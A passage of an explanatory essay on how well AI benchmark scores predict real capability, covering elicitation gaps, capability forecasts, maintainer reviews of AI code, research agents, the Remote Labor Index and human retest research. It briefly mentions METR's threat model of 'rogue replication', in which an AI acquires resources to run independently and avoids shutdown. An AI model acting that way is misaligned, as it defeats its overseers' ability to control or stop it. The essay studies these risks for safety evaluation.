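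The number of runs need not exceed HAL's. Testing 20 models in five scaffolds on nine benchmarks with 15 tasks each, and running everything twice, would take 27,000 runs. With Hardy and colleagues' combined estimates, their formula gives this design a reliability of about 0.89 for ranking models, even without counting the repeats, compared with 0.73 for the same tasks in one scaffold. These projections are rough because the true model–scaffold variance could be almost zero or nearly three times the estimate.

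High reliability would not show that the scores predict results on new benchmarks or scaffolds. To test that, the evaluators would have to hold out whole benchmarks and scaffolds and predict each model's results on them from the rest of the data. To find out whether the predictions still hold after fine-tuning, they would also need to test each model before and after the same fine-tuning.

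## Forecasts for improved models and results in real work

A leaderboard score measures a model's performance on the day of the test. Within months, users may build better scaffolds for the model, and its developer may train a stronger successor. Anyone who uses the score to judge danger or usefulness is therefore predicting how the model or its successor will perform after further improvement or in real work.

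### Why a safety evaluation needs an upper estimate

A firm buying a coding assistant wants to know how well it will perform in the firm's own setup, while a safety evaluator wants to know the most that anyone could get a model to do, because someone trying to misuse it can choose the best tools and try many times. In safety evaluations, underestimating a model is also more dangerous than overestimating it, since a developer that wrongly thinks a model is harmless may release it without safeguards.

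Let S(m) be a model's average score with elicitation method m, which could be a prompt, a scaffold or a round of fine-tuning. The evaluator measures

best measured score = max S(m), over the methods the evaluator tried

but needs to know

upper limit = max S(m), over all the methods anyone could use

Apart from noise, a model's measured performance can't exceed the best performance it can reach. Even a careful evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on capability, and weak elicitation makes that bound too low to be useful.

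Better scaffolding can raise a model's score substantially. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. On a test of dangerous skills with a safety threshold of 50%, a gap like that would mean the model stayed below the threshold in the simple scaffold but exceeded it in the better one.

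Evaluators could add a margin for later improvements if they knew how large such improvements usually are. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues tried to measure them on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a new tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without the tool would take five times the compute, the gain is five. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain of more than five, and some more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

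Those figures came from published results for old models, so they are a poor guide to the right margin today. The margin also varies between tests. Pimpale and colleagues found a much smaller difference between simple and well-developed scaffolds on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, probably because few people had worked on scaffolds for it.

### Forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead

Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well the best models would do on three agent benchmarks at the start of 2026. They predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then use that rating to predict its benchmark score.

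1. Select the leading models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on Chatbot Arena.
2. Fit a straight line to their ratings over time: rating = c × date + d.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score, using all the models with results: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b))).
4. Put a future date into the line, then put the resulting rating into the curve.

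The intermediate step helps because many more models have ratings than have scores on a difficult agent benchmark. Ratings also have no maximum, whereas a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%.

To check the method, the researchers took 38 models with scores on six older benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting the method to all the earlier groups. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release date. A version that used the first principal component of benchmark scores instead of the ratings had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but leading models often lack the scores it requires.

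This only moderately supports forecasts nearly a year ahead, because some test periods were as short as two months and the six older benchmarks consist of questions and short exercises, not long tasks with tools.

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for the agent benchmarks. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in their own scaffold, which provided a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards.

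| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering; experts score 1) | 0.73 | None |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%. The paper forecast that well-elicited models would reach 90% on that benchmark around March 2026, and that models in the simple scaffold would reach it in January 2028. Better elicitation therefore moved the forecast date forward by almost two years.

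When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best published score was 80.9%, six points below the high forecast. The forecast did well for one made a year earlier. Predicting that scores would stay at 62.2% would have given an error of 19 points.

The error may be due as much to the benchmark as to the forecast. The S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 100%, but the faulty tests OpenAI found could limit even a perfect programmer to about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too cautious because it did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

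The low forecast was probably too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved at least 63 of 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks (66%) when Epoch AI ran it in a standard scaffold. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's scaffold may be better than the one Pimpale and colleagues used. But the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds could plausibly have narrowed if developers now train models to do some of the planning that scaffolds used to provide.

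The forecast is for the best score at a given date, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate how much a particular model would gain from better elicitation. That would require scores for many models with and without that elicitation.

### METR's forecast for successors to GPT-5

METR has made a forecast that applies more directly to safety. After evaluating GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or to "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and avoids being shut down.

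METR was able to check this with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The improvement followed the trend of earlier models, as METR had expected.

The 95% interval runs from 75 minutes to almost six hours, but the evidence of improvement is stronger than that width suggests, because the comparison between the models is more reliable than either time horizon alone. Both models did largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would shift both results in the same direction. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, for example, both time horizons rose by about 28%. However, the comparison covers just one successor, and only a very large jump would have contradicted a forecast of low risk.

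METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance in the next six months. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally before release. METR used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting range, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

METR would have had trouble confirming a figure that high with its own tasks. An imaginary agent that matched the best result of any real agent on each task would have a measured time horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. The forecast also assumes no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

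Weak elicitation could have made the starting point too low, so METR looked for signs of it. Allowing more than 5 million tokens per task helped only modestly, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's own, though on a slightly different set of tasks. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR did not independently verify such assurances, and OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report before publication.

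METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would not be enough for either danger, partly because speeding up research tenfold would require almost complete automation of engineering, since reviewing and correcting an AI's code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR also observed that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its benchmark, so it treated benchmark results as a rough upper estimate of real ability.

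By that argument, a test that overstates real performance, as benchmarks are often criticized for doing, can safely be used to rule out danger if the evaluator has elicited the model well. The estimate is no longer safe if better elicitation would raise performance by more than messy conditions lower it. METR's report doesn't show that messy conditions always have the larger effect.

### Should developers test versions trained for a dangerous task?

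Developers can get a higher estimate by fine-tuning a copy of the model for the dangerous task and testing that copy. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that all leading developers should do this. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and OpenAI's public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. A reader who had worked on dangerous-capability tests since 2022 replied that everyone had expected fine-tuning to become part of them, but that it was still not normal practice almost three years later.

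The case for these tests is strongest when outsiders can fine-tune the model, as they can if the developer publishes its weights. A developer may also use specialised versions internally, and the post's author says companies don't seem to test these either. If outsiders can use a model only through a restricted service, testing better scaffolds may be more relevant, unless the evaluator is worried about theft of the weights or about the developer's next model.

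Fine-tuning might teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already has. This matters for measuring the original model's ability, but much less for an upper estimate. If an attacker could realistically obtain the data and money to do the same training, the new skill is part of the risk. Fine-tuning can also make the model more dangerous, so the developer has to keep the tuned copy secure.

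Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a high estimate, though. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, brief training lowered some scores, but longer training raised them above their original level. An evaluator who trains a model badly could therefore conclude that the model is safer than it is.

Outside evaluators may not have access to the strongest version of a model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they tested a different model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Hinchcliffe (2026) explains in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Anthropic later released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different restrictions. A score for the more restricted version may be weak evidence of what the underlying model could do without those limits.

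### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR's observation that agents do worse in real settings needs evidence of its own. Software is a good place to look because open-source projects already have people, called maintainers, who decide whether to accept proposed changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares their decisions with the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means adding it to the project.)

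METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were for 95 tasks and came from five models that Epoch AI had run in a single scaffold. For its main results, METR counted every change that had not passed the tests as rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, without being told which changes came from people. They accepted 68% of these, although the projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

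After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24.2 points higher on the automatic tests than in maintainers' reviews, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

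The true gap could be somewhat smaller, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 tasks. But OpenAI's audit found that overly narrow tests were common among the benchmark's hardest problems.

The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't see the gap as a fixed limit on ability. Part of the gap is a failure of elicitation, since nobody had set the models up to meet the maintainers' standards.

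Time horizons based on the tests and on the maintainers' judgments can differ in level but still put the models in the same order. METR's appendix allows a rough check of this, because it gives both time horizons for each model.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
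| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

The same model ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last when maintainers judge the code. METR found that GPT-5's code was noticeably worse in quality than the recent Claude models' code. Of the ten pairs of models, six are in the same order on both measures, three are reversed and one is tied in the maintainers' judgments, so Kendall's tau is 0.3.

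This is weak evidence of a ranking failure because it comes from only five models. Three of them passed almost the same number of tests, so their order could easily change in another run. METR also warns that these time horizons are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

In the same figures, the tests overstate the time horizon by a factor ranging from 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 for GPT-5. A simple correction, such as dividing every result by the same factor, is therefore unlikely to work.

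Developers' progress may also look slower when maintainers judge the code. The adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when judged by maintainers than by the tests, but this difference was only borderline significant and largely disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best when released.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

Research often has a less clear goal than a software fix, even if tests and maintainers disagree about what counts as a successful fix, because part of the work is deciding which question to pursue and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents handle research with "shadow evaluations", in which they gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public and had the paper's authors grade the result. The agent couldn't have found the answer online or seen it in training, and the graders had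 spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the training data of a model for tabular data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 for model use and separate funds for experiments.

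The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote papers about negative results. In the study of data changes, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed.

A larger budget probably wouldn't have helped much, since both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. Feedback didn't help much either. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewing copy of the model never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

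The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with people stepping in only for a few problems such as a bug in the scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators predicted the overall result more accurately, giving a median chance of only 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

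The researchers repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. OpenClaw alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the poor results. But a better scaffold might still help, and the bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could affect a close decision, but the papers had obvious faults, including exceeding the conference's page limit.

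Agents have beaten human experts on research tasks with an automatic score, such as making a small language model train faster. Someone who read those results could reasonably predict the good engineering in this study but would probably overestimate the research. The study tested two models and both failed, so it can't show whether a model with better benchmark scores also does better research.

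### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page describes 240 projects collected from 358 verified freelancers. Each project has the client's instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

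These were real commissions, but the index still differs from real work. For example, it leaves out projects that required direct contact with the client, so an agent never has to ask what an unclear instruction means. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on the index and two similar benchmarks to rise with practical usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

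*Remote Labor Index* reports that the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard when the benchmark launched in October 2025. Scores have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models, and Hinchcliffe reports higher scores that Anthropic published in November 2026.

| Model | Automation rate (%) | Reported by |
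|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | Anthropic, cited by Hinchcliffe |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | Anthropic, cited by Hinchcliffe |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | Anthropic, cited by Hinchcliffe |

(An early report gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this covered 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the rest.)

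The Center for AI Safety improved the setup for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so better models are not the only reason for the increase. It ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and gave each model control of a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work, and the first one revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The center says the revision loop improved results, but it doesn't give scores for older models in the new setup, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the models.

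Small differences in the table mean little, such as the gap of about one project between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 leads both by about 48 projects, which is much too large to be due to chance, though it could partly reflect differences in setup.

The center also tested whether an AI could replace the human graders, and found that it ranked models well but scored the newer ones too high. The center adjusted an automated judge until its results matched the human graders' average of about 3% on four older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times their human-graded scores of 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

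The judge often couldn't use professional software well enough to inspect the work. GPT-5.5, for instance, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A grader would have to open the 3D file to notice. As with METR's time horizons, a correction based on older models didn't hold for newer ones.

The Remote Labor Index also shows a limit on forecasts based on time horizons. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds reasonably well for software. In the index, however, models did no worse on longer projects. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. An evaluator therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software to predict which freelance jobs a model will be able to do.

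### Few comparisons across several models

Few studies compare benchmark scores with results in real work across several models. METR's maintainer study, the clearest example here, covers five models. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a tau of 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time, so a study this small can detect only very strong agreement.

Even measuring people's work directly may not help rank models. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. This is evidence that people can misjudge a model's usefulness from its benchmark score. It can't show whether a model with a higher score would have slowed the developers less. Testing that would require assigning different models to similar developers.

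Epoch AI has started to test models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

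That gap is in the level of performance, and the order of the models could still be right. The Remote Labor Index provides a little evidence that it is. Hinchcliffe gives Capabilities Index scores of about 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, with overlapping margins of error, and Fable 5.2 also completed about twice as many freelance projects. The two measures agree on which model is better, but a buyer who saw only the Capabilities Index scores would not have expected such a large difference in completed projects.

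There is even less evidence about fine-tuned models. The hospital group choosing a model to fine-tune would need a study that fine-tuned several models on the same data, ranked them on a benchmark, and then measured how well each did in a hospital. None of these field studies did that, so a good train-before-test result is still a prediction about how a model will do on other tests, not how it will do in a hospital.

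## Comparisons with human practice and test preparation

Psychologists have compared people's test scores with their later performance for far longer than anyone has tested language models. Their record supports a common defence of scores from fine-tuned and scaffolded models, which is that preparation and tools shouldn't make a model's score meaningless because they don't make a person's score meaningless. A medical school applicant may spend months preparing for the entrance exam, and universities still use her score because it helps to predict how she will do on the course. She may also use a calculator in the exam, and as a doctor she will work with notes, reference books and colleagues.

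Most people prepare for important exams, so the known correlations between exam scores and later performance already reflect any predictive power lost to preparation. Reeve, Heggestad and Lievens (2009), in *Modeling the impact of test anxiety and test familiarity*, take 0.50 as a rough average for the correlation between general ability and outcomes such as school grades and job performance. Psychologists dispute the size of such figures. SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, discusses a 2022 critique of the statistical methods behind them in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?* But the argument holds as long as the correlation is high enough to be useful.

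It rests on five premises:

1. Preparation raises people's scores modestly, and by similar amounts.
2. A score after preparation reflects the same ability as before and predicts as well.
3. What people learn by practising for a test carries over to other work.
4. Models learn enough like people for the human results to apply.
5. A scaffold helps a model in the way that notes or a calculator help a person.

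### How much people gain from practice

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took a cognitive ability test more than once. Across 107 samples and 134,436 people, scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. That is about four points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The gains were larger when people received coaching and when the second test was identical to the first.

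In *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) examined 122 studies with up to four sittings and found that scores stopped improving after the third.

Some individual studies report bigger gains. Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005), in *Retest effects in operational selection settings*, found that applicants to medical school in Belgium who retook the tests improved by a third of a standard deviation on a knowledge test and half a standard deviation on a test of cognitive ability. Part of such a gain can be luck, because people who retake an entrance exam usually did badly the first time. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and the people retaking it scored one standard deviation below average, their scores will rise by an average of 0.1 standard deviations even if they learn nothing.

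Whether everyone gains equally matters more for rankings than the size of the gain. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose about ten IQ points at each repeat. The rate of improvement in overall scores did not differ significantly between people, so their ranking would stay the same. However, a sample of 203 could be too small to detect moderate differences, and people did improve at different rates on tasks of speed and creativity. *Can I retake it?*, a study of 403 employees seeking promotion, found that women and younger candidates gained more from a second attempt than men and older candidates did.

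AI models don't gain so equally. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, the same fine-tuning helped older models far more than newer ones.

### What a second score predicts

The evidence on whether a retest predicts as well as a first test is mixed. The result that most threatens the argument comes from *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007), which studied 941 candidates in a high-stakes setting. It compared the same people's first and second results, and people who retook the test with people who didn't. It found no bias at the first sitting. Scores from the second sitting depended less on g, the general factor in human abilities, and more on memory, and they no longer predicted later performance.

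Other studies did not find that retesting lowers predictive validity. *Effects of g‐Loading and Time Lag on Retesting in Job Selection* examined tests for mechanical jobs and found no significant difference in predictive validity on retesting. Two studies found an improvement. In the Belgian admissions data, Lievens, Buyse and Sackett found that second scores on the knowledge test predicted performance better than first scores. Among the employees in *Can I retake it?* who retook a job knowledge test, second scores correlated with later job performance at 0.38, compared with 0.27 for first scores.

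The type of test may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who studies for a chemistry exam learns chemistry, which the exam is supposed to measure and the course will require, whereas someone who practises abstract puzzles may mainly learn to recognise those puzzles. If this explanation is right, whether training makes a benchmark score less informative depends on what people infer from the score. Training a model on medicine might not weaken the claim that it knows medicine, while training it on ARC-AGI puzzles would weaken the claim that it can solve unfamiliar problems. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing a handful of studies that also differ in other ways.

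Reeve and colleagues show mathematically why preparation can lower or raise predictive validity. They add test anxiety and test familiarity to the standard model of a score. Familiarity here means knowledge that helps on the test but is separate from the ability it measures, much like preparation in the score equation. Without anxiety and random error, and with the variance of later performance set to 1, their formula reduces to

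r = [cov(G, Y) + cov(F, Y)] / √[var(G) + var(F) + 2cov(G, F)]

where G is general ability, F is familiarity and Y is later performance. Their simulation sets var(G) to 1 and cov(G, Y) to 0.50. The table adds illustrative values for familiarity, with a variance of 1 wherever people differ in it and no correlation with ability.

| Familiarity with the test | cov(F, Y) | Correlation of score with later performance |
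|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 0 | 0.50 |
| Varies, unrelated to later performance | 0 | 0.35 |
| Varies, greater for people who later do well | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Varies, greater for people who later do badly | −0.3 | 0.14 |

Familiarity with a test can improve prediction if it comes from a trait that also helps later performance. A student may know the test well because she is diligent, and her diligence will also help her on the course. A model's familiarity comes from its developer's choices, which may have little to do with how useful the model is. Building thousands of varied programming exercises could improve both the score and the product, but generating variations of benchmark questions may improve only the score. In a simulation, Reeve and colleagues found that the effect of familiarity on validity depended heavily on how familiarity relates to the outcome, and they note that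 psychologists have few good estimates of that relation even for people.

Lievens, Buyse and Sackett also found that, among applicants with the same test score, those who passed at the first attempt did better in their studies than those who passed at the second. A university that treated the two groups alike would expect too much of the second. An AI leaderboard that mixes heavily prepared and unprepared models can mislead in the same way, because it lacks measurement invariance.

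### Whether practice carries over

Psychologists have also asked whether practice gains reflect an improvement in general ability, or g. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007) combined 64 studies in which people retook sets of ability tests. The more strongly a test depended on g, the smaller the gain on it. The correlation was −1.00 after statistical corrections, and they concluded that none of the gain was in g. *Effects of g‐Loading and Time Lag on Retesting in Job Selection* also reports smaller gains on tests that depend strongly on g.

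That correlation describes how gains vary between tests, so it can't show that general ability stayed the same. Suppose three tests have loadings on g of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and people gain 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations on them. The correlation between loadings and gains is exactly −1, but people improved even on the test that depends most on g.

Research on computer games sold as brain training gives more direct evidence. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons et al., 2016) reviewed the studies that companies cite to support these products. It found plenty of evidence that people get better at the exercises they practise, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distant tasks or in everyday life.

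Test practice mostly doesn't carry over to other work for people. Human test scores can still predict later performance because ordinary practice changes them only a little, and by fairly similar amounts from person to person. Neither condition holds for a model after heavy training, so the comparison with human exams doesn't justify relying on its score.

Narrow training may transfer more in models than brain training does in people. Ren and colleagues found that training a model on an arithmetic game raised its score on graduate science questions by nine points. Evidence from people is therefore a weak basis for concluding that models will transfer poorly or that their benchmark scores will be as valid as human exam scores.

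### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a different human comparison. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asks which will have the better career, and Patel picks the second. Sutskever says models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

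He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged. He gave the example of a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user complains. He suggested that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks partly with evaluations in mind, perhaps without intending to, and that models generalise much worse than people. Either could produce a gap between test results and practical use, and together they would widen it.

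The story is a thought experiment, and the two students differ in talent as well as practice. If both score 90, and practice contributed 40 points to the first student's score and 10 to the second's, they would have scored 50 and 80 without it, so the second student is likely to do better at unfamiliar work. The extra 9,900 hours may not have harmed the first student, whose career might have been even worse without them.

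This interpretation agrees with the Belgian finding that the same score predicts less for someone who needed more attempts. It gives a reason to discount a heavily trained model's score, but no reason to think the training made the model worse. If all developers trained their models equally hard and the models gained equally, the discount would be the same for every model and the ranking would not change.

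Patel's main reply is that the comparison leaves out pre-training. He asks what the second student was doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answers only that some people have an "it" factor. Patel then mentions the idea that pre-training resembles the first 15 or so years of a person's life. On that view, a model that trains on contest problems has already had a broad education, as the second student had. Sutskever accepts some similarity but points out that a 15-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training. He thinks teenagers know much less than models but know it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make. He gives no way to measure this depth, so the claim is hard to test.

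Patel also suggests that if practising for contests doesn't give a model good judgment about a real codebase, developers could train it on many more kinds of work. Alternatively, he says, they could find a method that lets a model learn from one kind of task and improve at others. Both could make a model more useful, but they affect what a benchmark score predicts. If the usefulness comes from broader training, the score will predict performance mainly on the kinds of work that the developer covered, whereas better generalisation should make it predict performance on other work too.

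Results since the interview don't settle which is happening. The best reported score on the Remote Labor Index has risen steeply, so models have become much better, at least at the paid projects it contains. The increase could come from broader training, better generalisation, better scaffolds or a mixture.

### How a model's training differs from studying

The human studies cover very little practice compared with what developers give models. Scharfen and colleagues' analysis covers up to four sittings, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prepared models for GSM8K by training them three times on a set of about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent one minute on each problem would need 10,000 hours to go through the set once, which is how long Sutskever's first student practised. The plateau that psychologists found after three sittings therefore does not show what happens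 with this much practice.

Human exams are also informative partly because practice is limited. Students in the same class have had roughly the same lessons, so differences in their scores partly reflect how fast they learn. Employers value fast learning because the job will require new skills. A developer can make up for a model's slow learning with more data, so the model's score is weaker evidence of how easily it would learn something else.

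It is hard to compare how many examples models and people need, because both may already have learned some of what a task requires. Sutskever says that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, though he accepts that evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement. He thinks evolution can't explain people's ability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have shaped, and concludes that people are simply better learners than models. However, the teenager has been looking at cars since early childhood, and a model can also adapt quickly when it already has the underlying skill. In Wang and Heckel's method, one question with a known answer was enough to teach a model the format of a benchmark.

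People also keep what they learn. *Estimating retest effects in longitudinal assessments of cognitive functioning in adults* (2004) used data from adults who repeated the same tests after intervals of less than a week to 35 years, and estimated that the benefit of an earlier test took seven years or more to disappear. More importantly, a new employee keeps learning at work. Sutskever says that people start out lacking a huge amount of knowledge and rely on this continual learning. A released model normally has fixed weights, so whatever it works out during one task is lost unless the scaffold stores it or the developer trains the model again. An exam partly predicts how a person will improve in the job, but a fixed model doesn't improve in this way.

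Fixed weights make prediction easier in one way, because the same model will be available next month with the same abilities. People change, and *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024) used 205 long-term studies of 87,408 people to examine how well they keep their relative positions. The advantage of fixed weights ends when a developer replaces the model or fine-tunes it further. Further training can also remove skills that a person would never lose by studying. Cramming for a mathematics exam doesn't stop a student from following written instructions, but OpenThinker2-7B, one of the reasoning models that Huan and colleagues tested, had become much worse at it.

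Predicting job performance from a human's exam score also relies on abilities that the exam doesn't measure because nearly all candidates have them. An engineering exam, for example, doesn't check whether candidates can remember what they did yesterday or notice that they are repeating a mistake. The members of the public who tested ARC-AGI-3 used such abilities in games they had never seen. A model can pass the engineering exam without these abilities. The model in Sutskever's example can write a complicated program and still alternate between two bugs. Evaluators therefore have to test these abilities separately in models.

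Developers also have far more control over preparation than students do. A developer can select pre-training text by its similarity to benchmark questions, which is like a student redesigning her schooling after seeing the exam. Sutskever has heard that every company has teams producing new reinforcement learning tasks, and he thinks the teams take inspiration from the evaluations they want to do well on at release. Patel replies that the real "reward hacking" (gaming a training objective) is done by researchers who focus too much on evaluations.

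Examiners have some ways to limit the effect of practice on scores, such as writing new versions of a test. Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, randomly assigned 960 people to five conditions and tested everyone twice, about a month apart. Their results suggest that people improve because they learn while taking the test, and that an adaptive first test, which picks each question to suit the person's level, substantially reduces the gain. An adaptive first test won't work in the same way for models, because a model with fixed weights doesn't carry learning from one test to the next, and its preparation happens in training, which the examiner doesn't control.

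### Notes, calculators and colleagues

The case for scaffolds is simpler than the case for training. Hardly anyone does skilled work without tools, so testing a programmer without a computer would be pointless. The same reasoning suggests that evaluators should give a model whatever software it would have when deployed. But examiners also ask whether a form of help replaces something the exam is supposed to measure.

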